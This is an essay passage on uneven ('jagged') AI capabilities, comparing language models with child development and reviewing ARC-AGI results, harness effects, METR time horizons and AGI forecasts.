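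No single visual age would fit Gemini. It answered 83% of the questions correctly in one set about following lines, but 13% in another where it had to work out which lines connect which things. Adults scored 100% on the first set and 89.5% on the second. Chen and colleagues think that models turn a picture into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact shapes, and reason from that, whereas people compare the shapes directly.

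A later result suggests that part of the problem is simpler. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method of resizing pictures and inspecting them more closely before answering. The method raised the average score of four models across all 388 questions from about 44% to 72%, so the models must have been missing details that they were able to use once they saw them. Questions that involve following lines or paths improved least, from 40% to 51%, so seeing the picture better is not enough for every question.

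### The order in which a model learns language

Test scores from finished models are indirect evidence about the order in which a model learns to pass children's tests, because different models had different training. Researchers can study that order directly by saving copies of one model as it trains and testing each copy.

In 2023, Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King trained 48 versions of GPT-2 from scratch and gave each copy saved during training 96 short tests of grammar and meaning. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. The models learned the skills in a consistent order, which partly matched the children's. But they began to improve at all the skills from the start, including those they mastered last.

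Raj Shah and colleagues (2024) studied aspects of thinking other than grammar, such as number sense and the way people group objects into categories. They found that the models behaved most like developing children during a period in the middle of training. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting text but came no closer to human thinking.

Language models learn individual words in a less child-like order. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that how often a word occurs largely determines when a language model learns it. Frequency matters much less for children, who say "ball" long before "the", although they hear "the" far more often.

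Some of a model's abilities depend on simpler ones for mechanical reasons. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes Catherine Olsson and colleagues' study of 34 models. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict the next word. At that point the models had formed "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. Induction heads depend on a simpler component in an earlier layer, which has to form first.

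This is evidence that a model can develop in steps, with one step making the next possible. It doesn't show that the steps follow the same order as a child's, because almost any system that combines simple parts into complex ones will acquire some parts before others.

### How strict the order is in children

Children move through Piaget's stages less neatly than his list suggests. An eight-year-old can be in two stages, depending on the question, because children don't apply a new idea everywhere at once, as Piaget himself knew. Most understand at about six or seven that spreading out coins doesn't change their number. Somewhat later they realise that rolling a ball of clay into a sausage doesn't change the amount of clay, and they may not see until nine or ten that it doesn't change the weight either.

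Other psychologists found some abilities in much younger children than Piaget had. Piaget tested babies' understanding that hidden objects still exist by seeing if they searched for them. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues instead measured how long babies looked at things. In experiments from the 1980s, babies a few months old looked longer when a screen appeared to swing through the space occupied by a hidden box. Baillargeon concluded that they were surprised because they expected the box to still be there. Some critics offer simpler reasons for the longer looks, but the results led many psychologists to accept that babies start with some core knowledge.

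Robert Siegler questioned whether children develop in steps at all. When he watched children do simple sums, he found that the same child might remember one answer, count on fingers for another and guess a third. As children grow, they use the better methods more often, but the old and new ones overlap for years. On this account, whether a child can add yet has no yes-or-no answer, and one failure doesn't show that the child lacks the ability. The same caution applies to models that solve one version of a problem and fail another.

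According to Luo and colleagues, even theorists who sympathise with Piaget have largely given up on stages, because they could not agree on when children reach them. Most still accept that children generally progress from simple abilities to complex ones. A model that is somewhat ahead in one area and behind in another therefore resembles a child in this respect. But the gaps that Piaget's critics found in children were only a few years wide, usually between versions of the same idea. The gap between Astra's counting and its mathematics is far larger.

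### A verbal IQ test for ConceptNet

In 2015 the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson and three colleagues published the results of giving an AI system the verbal part of an intelligence test for young children, the third edition of the Wechsler preschool scale. The system was ConceptNet 4, a large collection of common-sense statements developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It could not read the questions, so the researchers wrote short programs to translate them.

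ConceptNet's verbal IQ was average for a four-year-old. It did best on vocabulary and on saying what two things have in common, and moderately well on general information. It did worst on comprehension, which includes questions such as why people shake hands, and on word reasoning, in which the child guesses a thing from clues. In a word-reasoning example from Ohlsson and colleagues, the clues were that the animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat.

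The test scores both "tiger" and "farm" as zero, but a four-year-old might well say "tiger" and would hardly say "farm" after hearing that the answer is an animal. Answering "tiger" would show that the child had understood the clues but lacked a fact. ConceptNet had plenty of facts linking lions, cats and Africa, but did not use one clue to rule out answers suggested by another.

Ohlsson and colleagues also found that ConceptNet's same performance was below average for children aged five to seven, because older children answer more questions correctly. They warned against concluding that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities, and recommended the test for comparing AI systems with one another.

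Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, found the same effect in much stronger systems. They built ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler test for schoolchildren, which AI models had to do in a web browser, and converted the scores with age norms. They wanted to know whether a model could imitate a child of a given age, as a tutoring program might need to. Simply telling GPT-5.4 how old to be made little difference. It earned 53% of the available points when it was supposed to be 7 and 52% when it was supposed to be 16. Expressed as IQs, with 100 as the average for the age, those two results are very different:

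| | Against 7-year-olds | Against 16-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Language and verbal knowledge | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
| Visual reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |
| Overall IQ | 131 | 103 |

Judged by its overall score, GPT-5.4 is about as intelligent as an average 16-year-old. But its visual reasoning would put it in the bottom 3% of seven-year-olds, and its working memory exceeds the range the norms cover. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the tasks imitate the Wechsler test without using its questions, so the original norms may not fit them, and the speed score partly measures how fast a program can click. These problems can't easily explain such a large gap between language and vision.

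When Shen and colleagues imposed detailed limits on GPT-5.4's vocabulary, memory and reasoning, based on recordings and writing by real children, its total score did rise steadily with the age it was imitating. But it could imitate a young child's language much more easily than a young child's memory, and it still remembered nearly every sequence perfectly when imitating a child of six to eight.

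### The dispute over false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one version, a child learns that a sweet packet contains pencils and has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. Most three-year-olds answer "pencils", and most children pass at four or five.

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds, might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

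Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks by making small changes to the stories. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still expected her to believe that it held chocolate. It gave the same wrong answer when Sam could not read. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. The altered stories can distinguish a system that understands why Sam was mistaken in the original from one that has only learned how such stories usually end.

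Kosinski made his test much stricter before publishing the final version of his paper in 2024. To pass a task, a model now had to answer correctly in eight related stories, including some in which the character knows the truth. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5, which had scored 93% on the earlier test, now passed only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 passed 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. The first result had therefore greatly overstated what GPT-3.5 could do, but Ullman's objection no longer explained all of GPT-4's success.

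Researchers then asked whether models can use what they infer. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote stories such as one in which a shopper picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always said that she didn't know, but it was far worse at predicting what she would do, which is pay for them. Most people would think the second answer follows from the first. In later tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for understanding what other people know.

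In 2025 Ullman, Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa argued that the dispute lasts partly because researchers are asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the answers a person would give, and others ask whether it reaches them by a similar process. Better scores can settle the first question. To answer the second, researchers need to examine the model's patterns of error or its internal workings. The age at which children pass the test helps little with either question.

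### How much a child hears

Children and models also reach similar scores from very different amounts of language. Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, or at most about 84 million by the age of twelve. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests whether language models need far more words than a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers then test the model's grammar and basic understanding of language. The best models in the first year did better on these tests than some that had trained on trillions of words. A model can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

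The winners did not necessarily learn as children do. Some went through the same text hundreds of times, and in the second year the entries that used more computing power generally did better. Many teams also tried to imitate childhood by starting with easy text before harder text. This mostly failed to help, which is further evidence that a child's order is not the natural one for these models.

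A common reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, whereas a language model starts with random numbers, so the model's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their behaviour to wiring they are born with, which is why a foal can stand within hours of birth.

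As the reply says, a child doesn't start from nothing, but evolution can't have supplied anything like a trained network. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits per letter. In his calculation about vision, LeCun allowed 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits for all the connections in a brain, about 500,000 times as many. Genes can therefore supply general rules for building a brain, and perhaps some core knowledge, but no vocabulary and very few facts.

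Children also learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second in that time. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, more than all the text used to train Llama 3. But sight cannot be the main reason children need so few words, because children born blind also learn to talk well, with little or no delay.

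The same test score can mean different things for a child and a model. If a four-year-old knows as many words as most five-year-olds, a teacher can expect the child to keep learning quickly. A model with the same vocabulary may have needed a thousand lifetimes of reading, so its score isn't evidence that it will learn something new from a few examples.

### Equal mental ages in people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In the 1960s Edward Zigler proposed that children with a mild intellectual disability and no known brain damage develop in the same order as other children, only more slowly. He also claimed that they think in the same way as younger children of the same mental age. His opponents believed that the two groups differ even when their mental ages are equal.

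Later reviews by John Weisz and colleagues supported Zigler on the order. Children with a disability did about as well on Piaget's tasks as younger children of the same mental age, but they tended to do worse on tests of memory, attention and learning. So two children can follow the same order and have the same mental age but still differ in some abilities.

Differences are larger between some genetic conditions. Ursula Bellugi and colleagues compared adolescents with Williams syndrome and Down syndrome who were the same age and had similar IQs. Those with Williams syndrome were much better at language. Both groups scored very low at copying a pattern with coloured blocks, but they made different mistakes. The adolescents with Down syndrome usually got the overall shape right and the details wrong. Those with Williams syndrome often had the right pieces scattered without the overall shape.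 Someone teaching either group to copy the pattern would need to know about these mistakes, which don't appear in the IQ or the block score.

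## Whether the gaps close as systems improve

An AI system's weaknesses may disappear as companies build better models, or they may last because of how machines work and learn. People who rank AI on a single scale usually expect them to disappear. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected engineers to fix GPT-4's failures soon, and projected steady progress from the level of a smart high-schooler to that of an automated AI researcher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as humans and machines work differently internally.

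A system can also overtake people at everything and still be uneven. Suppose people score 100 on each of two tasks, and a system scores 150 on one and 30 on the other. If both of the system's scores quadruple, to 600 and 120, it beats people on both tasks, but the gap between its own scores grows from 120 to 480.

### An experiment with consultants

Researchers began to call AI "jagged" after an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly divided 758 consultants into three groups: one without AI, one with GPT-4, and one with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants did 18 small tasks connected with launching a new product. The others had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get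 it wrong.

On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster, and their results were 40% higher in quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4 could be the great skill leveler for consultants* reports that consultants who did poorly without AI improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%. On the business problem, 84.5% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

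The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and those it does badly. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on different sides of it. MIT Sloan notes that even these highly skilled workers could not easily tell which side a task was on. The experiment is good evidence that people can come to rely on a model for tasks it does badly, but weak evidence about how common such tasks are, because the researchers used only one, which they chose so that GPT-4 would fail. A test of a single model also can't show how long a weakness will last.

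### Why the gaps might last

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argued in a talk in October 2025 that AI may keep getting better and still do badly at important things. In Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of the talk, she gives four reasons:

- Some answers are easy to check. Companies can reward a model for correct mathematics or working code, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good.
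- Some jobs are easy to put into a prompt. A program is already text. A colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to deal with several awkward websites and outdated instructions, and has to know whom to ask for an exception.
- Some users have opponents. Nobody tries to trick a scientist's research assistant, but hackers will try to trick a system on the open web, and an enemy will try to trick a military one.
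- Some work is physical. Robots can already mix and test certain materials, but Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his own equipment and adjusts them until they work.

Her first reason has the most support, because models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming. The second and fourth reasons are more about what a model has access to than how capable it is, since a brilliant person who could only type messages would also struggle with the grants and the laboratory.

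Toner calls Aschenbrenner's chart of school stages "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but she objects that people who look only at the end of the curve ignore the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. For instance, a world where AI becomes good at finding security flaws years before it can fix them would be very different from one where it learns both together.

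Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, made a related argument that December in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing. He thinks one weak ability can keep a model from taking over a whole job. In a study he describes, GPT-4.1 helped reproduce and update twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about twelve person-years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases, which made up less than 1% of the errors.

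The best reply comes from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues, as Mollick reports, that human ability is more or less fixed while AI ability is growing quickly, so even the tasks AI is worst at will eventually be inside its frontier. This is what happens in the example with scores of 150 and 30.

The reply works only if the weak abilities are growing too. Mollick's main counterexample is memory. Language models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do, and in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, which would still be zero however many times it was multiplied. However, Mollick also expects companies to concentrate on whatever is holding their models back, and sometimes to fix it suddenly. His example is image generation, which had long been too poor for making slides until a new Google model made it good enough. His account is therefore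 hard to test, because it allows for a gap to last for years or close within a month. His more definite claim is that every such advance so far has left new places where people are needed.

### The ARC-AGI record

The ARC-AGI tests are the clearest record of gaps closing, because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The first version, released in 2019, remained hard for AI for about five years. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the first real progress.

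ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with thirty seconds for the first version. The best competition entry scored 55.5% on the first version in 2024 and 24.03% on the second in 2025, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best score by any model on ARC-AGI-2 was about 3% in May 2025 and above 90% by July 2026.

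The games of ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. With ARC Prize's standard software, Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that a model gets credit on these games only for levels it completes, loses some of that credit for using more moves than people do, and earns more for later levels. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level. This standard is demanding because many people did not complete every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

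With OpenAI's own software, Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96.0% of the game levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even if AI learned to finish the games. By Chollet's definition, under which learning from less experience shows more intelligence, this result is stronger evidence of intelligence than a high exam score. But the move count measures only experience inside the game, not how much the model had read beforehand.

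Scores on each new version of the test also started near zero, which supports the pluralists' expectation of new weak spots. Chollet proposes in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written with Knoop and colleagues, that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". By that standard it had not arrived in September 2026, because Astra still got most of Su and colleagues' counting questions wrong, although people could answer them. But the gaps are closing faster. The first version lasted about five years, the second sixteen months, and the third about six months if Astra's score with OpenAI's software counts. Part of the speedup may come from companies paying more attention to the test.

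Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model could invent new puzzles, solve them, check its answers and then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, it would have seen something close to almost any puzzle in the test, even if the test stayed secret. In one answer, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the numbers ARC uses for those colours, although its instructions didn't mention them. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles. It doesn't show that Google trained it to do well on the test, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the training helped.

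The games are harder to prepare for. Their designers made them unlike existing video games and checked that a program written for one game would be of little use in another. They also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players cannot rely on what they have read.

### The same model with a better memory

The software between a model and a test, known as a harness, determines what the model sees and what it can remember. After its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% on the games, OpenAI examined the harness and reported two problems in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

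OpenAI changed both. Its own harness kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, summarised the older part, a method called compaction. With no change to the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways on games it had not made public. The reasoning effort in the first column controls how long the model thinks before it answers.

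| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. The score depends heavily on how long the model thinks when it uses the standard harness, but hardly at all when it has the memory features. This suggests that with the standard harness, the model spent much of its thinking recovering what it had already worked out.

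This is the best evidence so far for Aschenbrenner's claim that models are "hobbled", meaning that the way people use them hides abilities they already have. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also look bad at these games. Some researchers object that the score relies on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the features that OpenAI and ARC Prize describe change what the model can remember without giving it instructions on how to play.

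A better harness explains only part of the improvement. Headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92.1 points. Replacing the model but keeping the standard harness raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and changing the harness added the other 37.2. The split would be different if the harness had changed first, since the new memory settings gave GPT-5.6 Sol only 25 points on the public games.

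Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a much larger effect. It reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands harness, compared with a score of 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company behind Strands was testing its own product, and the two runs may have differed in more than the software.

Some harnesses also do part of the task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that a harness can show the model the raw picture, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or just what changed after the last move. Giving a model its own earlier reasoning is like letting a person keep notes, but giving it a list of objects does some of the work of interpreting the picture. A high score with such a list therefore doesn't show that the model could have picked out the objects itself.

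The hobbling claim is less well supported for vision. Astra was already using its highest reasoning effort on Guo and colleagues' pictures and clips, and those questions don't require it to remember earlier moves. ResVision's resizing method helped other models, so some, but not all, of their weakness came from how they received the image. Success on the ARC games is weak evidence of visual ability, because OpenAI's tests gave the model each screen as text.

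### Where the spread remains

In July 2025 METR compared progress on nine benchmarks by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. On programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. On tasks where they had to use a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

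Both kinds of horizon were growing at about the same rate, so the ratio between them stayed roughly the same. If one horizon is 64 times longer than another and both double every four months, the shorter one takes six more doublings, or two years, to reach any given length. The ratio never shrinks, but systems eventually become able to do every particular task, much as Pueyo expects. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, so it was falling further behind.

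Models are also much less reliable than a 50% horizon suggests. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for tasks it completed half the time, but only 27 minutes for tasks it completed 80% of the time. GPT-5, released a few months earlier, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled between the two models, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR's margins of error were very wide, and both horizons have lengthened since, so this pair of models may not be typical.

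Coey explains in *On Jaggedness* that a single weak step can cause such a difference. If a task has twenty steps and a model gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task 82% of the time. If one of those steps instead works only half the time, it completes the task 41% of the time. Coey expects people to respond by rearranging work into sequences of steps that AI does well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that the consequences of a mistake also matter. An AI that writes a research report can be useful despite its errors, but one that buys the wrong thing wastes someone's money.

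The newest models are still uneven. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9%. Astra scored 41.4%, despite its strength in graduate-level science. These scores don't measure the size of the gap, since a low percentage may only mean that the test is hard. But different models led in different areas, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini in coding.

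The gap on physical tasks is large but shrinking. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version and 29.8% for Astra. It also did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Success on factory floors has so far been narrower. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but sorting parts is a small share of what people do with their hands.

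In car repair, a specialist model is still far ahead. Partly (2026), a company that makes software for repair shops, reports that its own model identified the exact variant of 19 in 20 cars, while the best general model identified 4 in 20. The gap was much smaller for finding the right part, at 75% to 63%. These are a company's claims about its own product. Its model could also use licensed data from more than fifty car brands, while the general models had the open web, so the gap may come mostly from access to data rather than ability.

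A new model can even be worse in some ways than the one it replaces. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using an older Claude model. This is one person's experience, but nobody would expect such a result if intelligence were a single scale.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model may have closed a gap because it became more capable in general, because its developers trained it for that kind of task, or because it now has better tools. The score alone cannot show which. *Jagged Intelligence*, by cussid-huaz, records an example from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and according to Karpathy this was largely because somebody at OpenAI added a lot of chess games to the training data, though it had looked like a benefit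 of size.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | Broader capability | Targeted training | Better tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, new software | little gain | little gain | large gain |
| New model, old software, familiar kind of task | large gain | large gain | little gain |
| New model, old software, a kind of task invented after its training | large gain | little gain | little gain |

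Outsiders have already made the first two comparisons for ARC-AGI-3. Both showed large gains, so better tools can't be the only explanation. The third comparison matters most to the dispute about a single scale, and it is the hardest to make. Testing systems on the private games comes close, since each game has its own rules. But developers can learn the format from the public games, and only they know whether they trained their models on thousands of imitations.

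Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 improved with robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. That would be evidence of broader capability, but outsiders can't check this claim either. Krakauer found a sign that the general factor may be weakening, which would favour targeted training as the explanation if it held up with more models.

A fair version of the third comparison would cover several unrelated weaknesses, such as counting objects, planning a summer camp schedule and operating an unfamiliar machine. An outside group would write the tasks in advance, keep them secret, and give them to successive models with the same software. If all the scores rose together, including those on tasks that no company had a reason to work on, that would be strong evidence that general progress closes the gaps. If only the scores on commercially valuable tasks rose, it would be because companies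 were paying to close those gaps one at a time.

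## What forecasts and safety thresholds assume

People who picture AI climbing a single scale tend to ask when it will reach human level, and may plan to take most of their precautions shortly before then. But if abilities improve separately, they will reach human level at different times, and some may already have done so.

### Dates for different definitions

On Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's forecasts, users predict when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. An older version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires one system to do four things:

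- Hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, a yearly Turing test.
- Score at least 90% on sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, using only images of the pages.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

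In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028. By late October, Metaculus showed September 2027, with a 50% chance that the date would fall between September 2026 and November 2029. The range could start in the past because judges may decide later that a system announced earlier had qualified. So some of the remaining uncertainty is probably about whether anyone will run all four tests on one system and whether the judges will accept the result.

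The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AI experts' spring 2026 forecasts for a much harder target. A commercial AI system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts forecast when most of their panel would agree that such a system exists. Their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

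These dates apply only if it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057.

The 23-year gap between September 2027 and 2050 is partly due to who answered. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. Comparing two answers from the same group better shows how much the definition matters.

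For a second Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system, the median forecast is November 2030, three years later than for the weaker version. This system must have robotic skills and, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

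A survey by the research group AI Impacts shows that wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. The group questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Yet an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours remarked about an earlier round of the survey. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, so neither date can be taken as the researchers' settled opinion.

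*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses another definition, which is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| What AI would have to do | Even odds by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the four weaker tests | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| Pass the stronger tests, including robotics | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | *My AI Opinions* |
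| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio |
| Outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Automate every occupation | 2098 | AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio |

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such a system already existed. The poll is small, but it shows that people can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they are given the same definition.

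### Steps of unequal size

Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal units, and measuring whether AI has become twice as capable also requires a true zero. Celsius has equal units but no true zero, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has the units needed for either claim.

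In this invented example, a new model comes out each year. The benchmark scores follow the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, for a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. The last column assumes that each step on the index quadruples the length of task a model can do.

| Year | Index | Benchmark score | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 18% | 1 hour |
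| 3 | 2.0 | 50% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 2.5 | 82% | 16 hours |
| 5 | 3.0 | 95% | 64 hours |

The index rises in a straight line. The benchmark score's growth speeds up and then slows as it approaches 100%, while task length grows faster and faster. Someone could therefore describe progress across the same five models as steady, slowing or accelerating. But all three columns put the models in the same order, and that order is much more reliable than the distances between them.

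The problem also arises with real models. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. According to the same post, if minutes measured capability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. The post suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case a doubled time horizon might be an ordinary step in ability.

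School stages are even harder to treat as equal steps. On Ho and colleagues' index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the earlier step had impressed many people more. Neither the index nor people's impressions can show which step was really larger. The step sizes on the index depend partly on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assumed.

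Forecasters can avoid the problem by predicting something with its own unit, such as task length in hours, which can be checked without a theory of intelligence. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the length of tasks that the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May, was already 3.1 hours, so the experts had probably been too cautious.

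### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. He expected computing power to keep growing and equal increases in effective compute to bring similar gains in ability. Events so far support the first expectation better than the second.

He thought the computation used for the largest training runs would grow about 3.2-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4, that trend gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2025. By the estimates available then, xAI's Grok 3 had used about twice as much as the trend predicted for its release date, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used a third to a half of the predicted amount. These estimates are rough because companies often keep the figures secret. The largest known clusters for a single training run had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, while his trend implied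 about 300,000. Total spending was close to what he had expected. His forecast for computing was roughly right in its first year, though individual training runs tended to lag.

Capability has also moved towards his target. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. In 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but even a much smaller rise would be a large change from 2024.

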